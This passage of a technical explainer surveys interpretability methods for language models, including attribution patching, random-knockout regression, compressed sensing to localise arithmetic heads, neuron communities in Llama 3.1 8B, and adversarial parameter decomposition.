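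The estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient changes with *h*. Suppose *m* equals *h* up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and *h* is currently 3. Removing the component lowers *m* from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the gradient score is zero. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is ⅓, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct score of 1. This method requires several backward passes instead of one.

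*AtP* (2024) reports that gradient scores can miss attention heads that already put nearly all their weight on one token, as well as components whose large positive and negative effects cancel out. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) had already proposed comparing activations with reference values, so that a component can get credit even where the gradient is zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) suggests scoring every head with a fast method, flagging the scores that look unreliable, and using a more accurate second-order estimate to correct only those.

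Regression on random knockouts removes many components at a time. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used it mainly on image classifiers. In one experiment, they removed a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50, recorded how far the score of the correct class was ahead of its closest rival, and repeated this 100,000 times. They then fitted a linear formula, which we can write as:

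*m* ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is 1 if the run removed filter *i* and 0 if it didn't. The weight *w*ᵢ is the filter's score, and it is negative for a filter that helps. On new random removals, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real results. Predictions from single ablations, the best of the four alternatives, reached only 0.34. This isn't very surprising. Each run removed 1,136 filters, while a single ablation describes a network that has lost only one.

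The scores mean different things. An ablation score measures the effect of removing one component from an otherwise intact network, while a gradient score extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change to that network. A regression weight is the average effect of removing the component when a random share of the others is also removed.

All of these scores also depend on the inputs. Shah and colleagues fitted a separate formula for every image. To measure a component's effect on a skill rather than a single answer, researchers can average its scores over many prompts, but a component that helps on half of them and does equal harm on the rest will then score zero. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but it treats help and harm alike.

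### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose two attention heads do the same job, so a model succeeds at a task as long as it has at least one of them. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so single ablations score both at zero. Their gradients are also zero, because turning one head down slightly has no effect while the other is working. The model still fails when both heads are removed, so these zero scores don't show that the heads are unimportant.

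We now remove each head at random with probability one half. Performance is always 1 when head A is present, but averages 0.5 when A is missing, because head B is also missing half of the time. A's regression coefficient is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and B's is the same by symmetry.

The regression has found both heads, but it hasn't revealed how they are related. Compare this pair with two others, one in which each head contributes half of the performance and one in which the task needs both heads:

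| | Either is enough | Each does half | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with both heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Performance with one head | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Performance with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-ablation score of each head | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Regression coefficient of each head | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The coefficients are identical in all three cases. Only the constant *b* differs, at 1.25, 1 and 0.75 respectively. In a real network with hundreds of heads, nobody could trace a change in that constant to a particular pair.

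The single-ablation scores distinguish the three pairs, but they sum to 0, 1 and 2, although the joint effect of the two heads is exactly 1 each time. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by score but measures the effect of intervening on a whole set separately, because it doesn't assume that the set's scores add up to that effect. More accurate gradients don't help with the first pair, because the ablation score they approximate is itself zero.

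Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, studied such arrangements in GPT-2 small and called them OR, ADDER and AND gates, in the order of the table's columns. Corrupting one connection at a time in a normal run reveals AND gates but misses OR gates. Restoring one connection at a time in a corrupted run does the opposite, since restoring either half of an OR gate brings the behaviour back. Chen and colleagues therefore ran both tests, and classed a connection as part of an OR gate if only restoring revealed it, an AND gate if only corrupting did, and an ADDER if both did.

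In a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while the AND gates tended to join components with different functions. This kind of redundancy therefore occurs in practice, and it explains why automatic searches can return different circuits on different runs. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one connection from each OR gate, and which one a search keeps can depend on the order in which it tries them. Deleting that circuit leaves each OR gate's other connection in place.

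### Five heads for arithmetic

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used random knockouts to look for the attention heads behind whole skills. They studied six Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They used compressed sensing, a family of techniques for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when almost all the numbers are zero. Here the numbers are the effects of removing each head, and each measurement is the model's accuracy on a task with a random handful of heads removed.

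Bair and colleagues make two assumptions. The sparsity assumption is that only a few heads matter much for any one task, and the additivity assumption is that removing several heads does roughly as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. If both hold, the number of measurements needed is proportional to *k* log(*N*/*k*), where *k* is the number of important heads and *N* the total. For five heads out of 1,024, this expression is about 27. The researchers used 100 or 200 measurements, compared with 1,024 for removing every head once. They then solved:

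minimise ‖*y* − β₀ − Φ*x*‖² / 2*M* + λ Σ|*x*ⱼ|

The vector *y* holds the *M* measured accuracies, Φ records which heads were removed for each measurement, β₀ is the baseline accuracy and *x* holds each head's effect. The last term is a sparsity penalty, like the one in an SAE, and sets many of the effects to zero.

Removing the five heads with the most negative coefficients lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 60.5 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 40.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing five random heads from the Llama model lowered it by about 6 points. The targeted removals lowered coding accuracy by 7 to 49 points, depending on the model. Across all the experiments, which also covered swearing and rhyming, average accuracy on four general benchmarks never fell by more than 3.7 points.

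Some of these heads seem to be involved in arithmetic generally rather than in one benchmark. Removing heads chosen with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a set of plain arithmetic questions by 60 points, and removing only two of them, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 35 points. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work by Nikankin and others had found that one of these two heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Using a quite different method, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found in *Matryoshka attribution* that the same two heads ranked near the top for subtraction, addition and questions about months.

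Llama 3.1 8B still solved about 38% of the GSM8K problems without those five heads, so they are necessary for its normal performance but not for all of its mathematics. They also aren't sufficient. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads, removed most of the others, and got poor results. They conclude that the heads "do not make up a self-contained circuit".

The method is also likely to miss heads that can replace each other. With two such heads, the regression coefficient is minus the knockout rate, so it is −0.5 only because the example removes half of the heads. Bair and colleagues removed 1 to 5% at a time, because removing too many heads makes a model perform badly at everything. For GSM8K on Llama 3.1 8B, they used 100 measurements and removed 2% of the heads in each. At that rate, a given pair would be removed together in only about one of every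 25 repetitions of the whole experiment, and in the other 24 both heads would look useless. ProxySPEX, a related method, does estimate interactions between heads, but its designers used 5,000 measurements for each group of three layers.

### Heads that many tasks share

Some heads were important for nearly every task. Removing one head in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in coding and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model started repeating sentences, and on one coding benchmark it answered every question with a function that checks for prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and found them in five of the six models, mostly in the first two layers.

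They filtered out the universal heads before reporting the task-specific ones. This is reasonable if the aim is to find what is specific to mathematics, but it affects how modular the model looks. The heads that mathematics depends on most are missing from the list of mathematics heads because other skills depend on them too. In a membership table, they would have a 1 in almost every column. Shah and colleagues also write that "Ablation is not removal", and some of the damage may be a side effect of zeroing the head's output.

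The study's closest test of a dangerous capability is WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads for the three subjects overlapped, and no method produced a large drop in accuracy. In two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the drop in all three subjects. But removing one of these heads also reduced accuracy to chance on MMLU, a general knowledge test in the same format. Bair and colleagues think that such heads handle multiple-choice knowledge questions rather than hazardous knowledge. If so, the smaller models may still be able to state the hazardous facts in ordinary prose after these heads are removed.

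### Circuits of neurons

Attention heads are fairly large units. Many researchers who wanted finer ones used SAE features because they assumed a circuit made of neurons would be too large to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that neuron circuits can be just as small as circuits made of SAE features.

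Their main test was subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The metric *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. To test a circuit *C*, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and calculated:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m*(nothing) is the result after replacing every unit. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does the job as well as the full model. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit removed and everything else kept, so its best value, confusingly, is 0. The two correspond roughly to sufficiency and necessity.

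Two changes closed the gap between neurons and SAE features. The first was to use the neurons' activations before a matrix mixes them into the MLP block's outputs. Earlier comparisons had treated those outputs as the neurons. The switch made circuits about 100 times smaller for the same quality. The second change was a better attribution score, RelP, which computes activation times gradient while treating certain quantities, including the attention weights, as constants at their current values. RelP needs one backward pass, while the researchers used ten for integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on Llama 3.1 8B.

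However, RelP freezes the attention weights, so it gives a neuron no credit for changing where a later head attends. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple, frequent task, and the sentences followed four templates. Arora, Wu and colleagues found interpretable circuits for some harder tasks, but didn't show that every behaviour has a small neuron circuit.

A small circuit also isn't necessarily a separate part, because each of those 200 neurons could belong to the circuits for a dozen other tasks, just as neuron 3 served both quotations and French. The result undermines one argument for SAEs, that neurons can't give compact explanations, but it doesn't show that a hard partition of the neurons exists.

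### What a cutoff leaves out

Turning scores into a circuit or a group requires a cutoff. Arora, Wu and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's five leading answers. They picked 23 of the 257 remaining neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of five of these groups altered the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model output the capitals of other states.

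These experiments show that the groups influence the answer, but not that the 23 neurons produce it on their own. The diagram leaves out 234 neurons that passed the cutoff and all those below it. A hundred neurons that contributed 0.4% each would supply 40% of the total, but none would pass the cutoff. A cutoff like this favours mechanisms that rely on a few strong neurons, so the circuits it produces will tend to look concentrated even if the computation is spread across many neurons.

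Bair and colleagues chose to remove five heads because they saw diminishing returns from removing more. In one of their runs on Llama 3.1 8B, though, there is no obvious gap after the fifth:

| Heads removed | GSM8K accuracy | Extra loss from the last head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5% | |
| 1 | 50.4% | 28.1 points |
| 2 | 47.8% | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 44.7% | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 38.9% | 5.8 points |
| 5 | 30.1% | 8.8 points |

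From the second head to the fifth, removing each head did more damage than removing the one before. If effects were additive and the ranking were accurate, each would have done less. Either the ranking is noisy or the later heads were partly compensating for the earlier ones. There is some evidence of noise, since with 100 measurements the regression's top five heads included on average only a third of the top five from direct ablation.

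One alternative is to keep the whole ranking and test it at every circuit size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues train their scores for this. At each step, their algorithm picks a random number *k*, gives the *k* highest-scoring components most of the weight, and replaces the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Since *k* keeps changing, the final ranking has to work for both small and large circuits. The method took first place on a public benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

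The size of that lead is hard to interpret because the benchmark averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, and faithfulness can be far above 1 when a circuit leaves out components that worked against the answer. Arora, Acharya and colleagues point this out and add a second measure that rewards small circuits with correct answers, on which their method and integrated gradients are much closer. A ranking is also of little help when two heads are interchangeable. Once a circuit contains one of them, adding the other doesn't improve the answer, so training does little to rank both highly.

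### Communities from ten million prompts

All of these studies started with a task that the researchers had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead collected scores on a huge variety of text and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million chosen to cover things like code and other languages. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token:

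*a* = | *h* × ∂ log *p*(*ŷ*) / ∂*h* |

where *ŷ* is the word or word fragment that the model considers most likely to come next. The score therefore concerns what the model predicts, whether or not it is right, and the absolute value means that a neuron pushing against the prediction can score as highly as one pushing for it.

Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and discarded the scores, so all five count equally from then on. If one neuron has 90% of a layer's total score, it counts the same as four others that hardly matter. If 50 neurons have 2% each, the top five hold only 10% of the total, and the data for that prompt omit the other 45. The researchers left out the last two layers because importance there seemed to be spread over more neurons.

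The researchers then built a graph with an edge between neurons that made the top five on the same prompts unusually often. Suppose two neurons are each selected on 1% of ten million prompts. By chance, both would be selected on about 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 30. If the real number is 1,300, the excess is more than nine standard deviations, which exceeds the eight required for an edge. Correcting for chance overlap stops neurons from being linked merely because both are important on many prompts.

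They then divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm, the successor to the Louvain method. Its resolution setting determines whether it produces a few large communities or many small ones. No single value suited every mechanism, so they used six values and pooled the results, keeping communities of up to 128 neurons.

The communities are so far only statistical patterns, so Shilov and colleagues tested them by ablation on about nine million new prompts. Each test applies to a chosen set of layers that contain members of the community. The researchers measured the change in the model's prediction by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes and grows with the change. If the model was certain of a word, a divergence of 0.2 means that the word's probability has dropped to about 82%, and 0.7 means about 50%.

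| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the community and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | Everything except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

The "always on" neurons are the 17 that ranked in the top five on more than 20% of prompts. Layer necessity is included because any group of neurons would pass the sufficiency test in a layer that contributes nothing to a prediction.

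### What 10.3% coverage means

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests. A prompt counts if a community accounts for the contribution of the MLP neurons in a single layer, while every attention head and all the other layers work normally, so the communities explain much less than a tenth of what the model does. Requiring one community to account for at least four layers reduces coverage to 8.7%, and requiring twelve reduces it to 3.3%.

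To see how many prompts would pass by chance, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the communities' sizes fixed. In a smaller version of the experiment, with a million prompts for discovery, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.9%. This difference shows that the grouping matters. The 2.9% probably comes from neurons so influential that almost any group containing them will pass.

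The same comparison supports the use of gradients. When the researchers selected neurons by the size of their activation alone, the communities covered only 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities did. Selecting them by gradient alone raised coverage to 6.3%. This fits the earlier doubts about grouping neurons by activity.

A language model sorted some of the communities by function, and most of these had narrow functions. About 42% completed common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20% mostly suppressed particular words that the model being studied would otherwise predict too often. Only 4% handled retrieval or computation, including addition and multiplication. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad, but none of the listed functions resembles a capability that would worry a regulator.

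The absence of a community also isn't evidence that a behaviour is spread over many neurons. The prompts may have contained too few examples of the behaviour, the scores may have missed the relevant neurons, or the algorithm may have split them between groups. The method can't connect neurons that work at different positions in a text, such as one that reads a number and another that adds it several tokens later.

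### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The best-studied community makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This shows that the community is specific to "an", but not that it handles most uses of the word. The researchers therefore took 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", without checking whether the community had passed on them, and tested six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

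Removing the community's six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential" with 75% probability, but with the six removed, its top prediction was "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. When the researchers instead kept the six and removed all but four "always on" neurons from the other 86,010 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. Within these layers, the six neurons are therefore both necessary and sufficient for most predictions after "an".

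Removing all the neurons except the four "always on" ones gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than the 4.99 from removing the six alone. Apparently, when the six are missing, some of the other neurons push the model towards the wrong words. None of these removals made much difference to the model's predictions on a few prompts, such as ones ending in "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the phrase itself.

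To find out how the six neurons divide the work, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community passed its tests and tried all 64 combinations of keeping and removing its members. The other MLP neurons in the six layers stayed off throughout, apart from the "always on" ones. These are some of the results, with each neuron identified by its layer:

| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
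|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except 14 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
| Only 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is by far the strongest on its own, but removing any one of the six neurons from the full set makes practically no difference. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can together produce most of the layer 14 neuron's effect, even with the other three gone. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which each neuron pushes towards the same result and several combinations are strong enough to produce it.

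This is a real example of the problem with the two interchangeable heads. Removing these neurons one at a time would give all six scores near zero, while keeping them one at a time would pick out the neuron in layer 14. Neither test would show that several neurons must be removed together to stop the behaviour. No single score per neuron could capture this, because each neuron's importance depends on which of the others are present.

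Perfectly interchangeable components have gradients of zero, but the six are only partly redundant, so their gradient scores were probably small rather than zero. They could still be selected because a neuron needed only to be among the top five in its layer. A fixed cutoff on the size of the score, like the one in the Dallas example, might have missed them.

Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundancy therefore has to be measured separately for each behaviour. Even testing every combination, as here, covers only the neurons that the method had already put in the community.

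### Neurons with more than one community

At each resolution, the Leiden algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one community. Shilov and colleagues warn that the model itself may not be divided this way. The algorithm will put a neuron that takes part in several mechanisms in only one of the corresponding groups, and it may separate neurons that work together. Pooling the communities from six resolutions lets a neuron appear in several of them, but only in one from each resolution.

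The graph could represent shared neurons, because a neuron can be linked to any number of others. As with spectral clustering, the overlap disappears when the algorithm assigns each neuron to a single group. The 17 "always on" neurons are the most widely shared, but they aren't in any of the final communities because the researchers removed them after the partition. These neurons were left switched on in the sufficiency tests, so a community that passes is sufficient only in combination with them. Shilov and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method should allow communities to overlap.

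## Splitting the weights into additive components

Any method that sorts whole neurons into groups has trouble with a neuron that serves two mechanisms. Parameter decomposition avoids this by writing the network's weights as a sum of components. Two components can each contribute to the same connection, so a weight of 3 might be split into 2 and 1. The contributions must add up to the actual weight, and the network should need only a few components for any one input.

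### One matrix, two ways to split it

In the first clustering example, neurons a1 and a2 feed b1 and b2. Leaving out the nonlinear functions, the network computes:

b1 = 3·a1 + a2

b2 = a1 + 3·a2

Here is one way to split its four weights between two components:

| Connection | Weight | Sum component | Difference component |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to b1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| a1 to b2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| a2 to b1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
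| a2 to b2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The sum component sends 2(a1 + a2) to both outputs. The difference component adds a1 − a2 to b1 and subtracts it from b2. Both use every neuron and every connection, so they would overlap completely in a table of neurons. Yet either can be inactive while the other is active. The difference component outputs zero when a1 = a2, and the sum component outputs zero when a1 = −a2.

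We could also put the two weights out of a1 in one component and the two weights out of a2 in another. These components also sum exactly to the original weights, and they are the better choice if a1 and a2 are never active together. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix allows many decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which one matches what the model does. Parameter decomposition methods therefore run the network on data and look for components that are each needed for few inputs.

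All four of these components are rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix *uv*ᵀ takes the inner product of its input with *v* and outputs *u* multiplied by the result, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. For the sum component, *v* is (1, 1) and *u* is (2, 2). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

### The first two methods

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. They wanted components that add up to the network's weights (faithfulness), that reproduce the output on any input with only a few of them (minimality), and that each use as little machinery as possible (simplicity). Each component is a full set of weights for the whole network, so it can extend over several layers. Training repeats three steps:

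1. Use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on the current inputs.
2. Add up the *k* components with the highest scores and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components so that this output comes closer to the original, the sum of all components comes closer to the original weights, and the active components have lower rank.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with only small errors. One network computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread its functions over several layers.

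*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults of this method. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The method works only for a narrow range of settings, including *k*, which someone has to guess in advance. And gradients are often a poor guide to what removing a component would do, for example when the component's effect has levelled off.

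Their own method, from June 2025, saves memory by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The method trains small networks to predict how necessary each subcomponent is on each input, instead of using gradients and a fixed *k*. It then tests these predictions by removing random amounts of whatever was predicted to be unnecessary. It solved all the earlier toy problems and two harder ones on which the first method had failed. But a mechanism made of several subcomponents has to be reassembled afterwards, which was easy only because the researchers already knew how the toy networks worked.

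*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the whole of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, keeps the rank-one subcomponents and the random removals. It adds a search for the most damaging removals and a penalty on subcomponents needed for too many inputs.

### Causal importance and the five loss terms

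For every subcomponent at every token position, a separate network predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay at full strength, and a value of 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1

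The mask is therefore between *g* and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 0.3 can lose up to 70% of its strength, while one with *g* = 1 can't lose any. The masked subcomponents add up to new weight matrices, and the model should give nearly the same output with these as with the originals.

The network that predicts *g* is itself a transformer. Its listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Any claim that the model doesn't need a subcomponent on a given input relies on this larger network, which nobody has decomposed.

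Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks a search can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | Importance values above zero |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs |
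| Delta penalty | The part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out |

The last term concerns a remainder, Δ, which is the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. Adding Δ to that sum gives the original matrix exactly. The importance of Δ is always zero, so the model should work equally well with or without it.

Frequency minimality is included because a low-rank subcomponent can still have more than one function. If two unrelated mechanisms write in the same direction *u* but read different directions *v*₁ and *v*₂, their sum is *u*(*v*₁ + *v*₂)ᵀ, which is still rank-one. Importance minimality doesn't favor separating them, because the merged subcomponent matters only on inputs where one of the two would matter anyway. Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency penalty partly because some subcomponents had seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the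 inner product with *v* was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

The frequency penalty grows slightly faster than the number of uses. If the model uses a subcomponent *s* times in a batch, the penalty is proportional to *s* log₂(1 + *s*). A merged subcomponent with 100 uses has a penalty of about 666, while two separate ones with 50 uses each have a combined penalty of about 567.

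### Why every combination must be removable

Suppose that component A raises the score of the next word "her" by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both could be given an importance of zero and still pass a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded components at once. But the model is using both, since removing only A lowers the score by 5 and removing only B raises it by 5. Adversarial parameter decomposition therefore requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded components is fully or partially removed, which forces A and B to have high importance.

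Without this rule, a decomposition could be a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate component for each training input that produces the right output for that input and counts as unimportant for all others. One last component makes the components sum to the original weights. This lookup table would reproduce every training output perfectly without revealing anything about how the network works. The lookup table fails once the other inputs' components can be switched back on in any combination, because they interfere with the output.

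The same rule discourages feature splitting. If training split one mechanism into many near-copies and marked only one as important at a time, switching the others back on would make the output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues provided between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use each time.

The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should give approximately the right output on both.

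The test guarantees that the important components are sufficient to produce the output, but not that they are necessary, because some components are redundant, like the two interchangeable attention heads. If A has an importance of 1 and its substitute B has an importance of 0, the output is preserved whatever is done to B, so the rule is satisfied. Importance minimality favours this answer over giving both an importance of 1. The decomposition would then list only A as responsible, although B would replace it if A were deleted.

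### Random removal and the worst case

Nobody can test every combination of masks, and testing random ones can miss serious problems. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unneeded components each change a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With random masks, the changes nearly cancel and typically add up to about 0.09. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones changes the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found this kind of weakness in decompositions trained with random masks alone, where some masks made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

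The search for harmful masks adjusts the values of *r* step by step to make the output as different from the original as possible, while training adjusts the subcomponents and importance values to reduce that difference.

Requiring complete resistance would be too strict, because in superposition, mechanisms that an input doesn't use can still add a little noise, which normally cancels out. The 1,000 small effects might be this kind of noise, in which case it would be misleading to call all those components important. The evaluation therefore has to use the same values of *r* for every input in a batch. Noise differs between inputs, so masks that exploit it on one input should do little harm on the others, while a systematic flaw affects many inputs at once.

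### What the decomposition of a small language model found

Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance exceeded one millionth. The model needed about 205 of them at each token position, or 2.1% of the live ones.

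They then left out the remainder Δ and measured how well the model predicts text with different masks. The last column shows the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What stays switched on | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between *g* and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
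| Subcomponents with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with *g* above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent at strength *g* | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents thus reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but a model made of only these predicts text no better than the original did after about 12% of its training. The loss is lower when random masks leave the supposedly unneeded subcomponents partly on than when those subcomponents are removed. If the model didn't need them, their presence would make no difference.

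The results are much worse when the search for harmful masks has more time:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The masks found after 160 steps remove only parts with low importance, yet they make the model far worse than this uniform one.

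Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition considerably more robust. They also suggest judging robustness by the removals that people are likely to perform. This standard suits a researcher who wants to remove a few components and observe the effect, since their choice is unlikely to match a finely tuned worst case. It provides weaker support for the claim that the unneeded components have no influence on the output.

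### Comparison with transcoders

Among feature dictionaries, the closest alternative to weight subcomponents is the transcoder, which predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, either with transcoders or with masked subcomponents. With each method trained in its usual way, the subcomponents raised the loss less at any given level of sparsity. This held whether sparsity meant the number of active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP block or active parameters.

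This comparison favours the subcomponents because their training aims at the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. The best transcoders now did better, but only under the conditions they had trained for. These are the increases in loss for per-layer transcoders and for subcomponents with *g* above 0:

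| Parts and training | Tested on the original model's activations | Tested on activations that include errors from earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original activations | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | About 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, a clear case of predicting the right output without using the network's own mechanism. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile, but inserting all four together still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99. The subcomponents' stability is good evidence that they stay closer to the original computation, though they were also trained with varied masks, which prepared them for tests like these.

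### Attention computations that cross heads

An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. A layer's query weights for all its heads sit side by side in one large matrix, and its key weights in another, so a single subcomponent can span every head. In the model's second attention layer, most query and key subcomponents had some weight in every head.

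That alone is weak evidence, because the weights in some heads might do nothing. Attention to the previous token provides stronger evidence. One head does this most, and researchers would normally call it the "previous token head", but several others do it too. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

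The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. This query and key together direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, again across several heads. Dividing the layer by heads would therefore split each behaviour between several parts, and the same part would contain some of both behaviours. Dividing the weights into subcomponents separates the two keys, but both behaviours still use the same query subcomponent.

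### Six subcomponents or 150

To study a single prediction, the researchers froze the subcomponents and searched for the smallest set needed to produce it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. One search found six subcomponents that raised this to 89.5% when everything else was switched off. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

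But when an adversarial search chose which subcomponents to keep alongside the six, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. The six can produce the right word but can't suppress other parts of the model that make different words more likely. Repeating the search for a small set with adversarial masks gave 150 subcomponents, and the worst masks still lowered the probability to 44.3%.

Testing only an isolated circuit can also make necessary subcomponents look unnecessary. In another example, the model had to close an angle bracket. In the full model, removing one layer's attention output subcomponents at the final position cut the probability of the correct bracket from 54.7% to 1.5%. When everything outside the 158-subcomponent circuit was switched off or turned down, removing the same subcomponents left the probability at almost 100%.

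Bushnaq and colleagues think most published circuits may have the same weakness, because researchers usually test them without an adversary. The small circuits are still correct in a narrower sense, because their parts are enough to produce a word when everything else is off.

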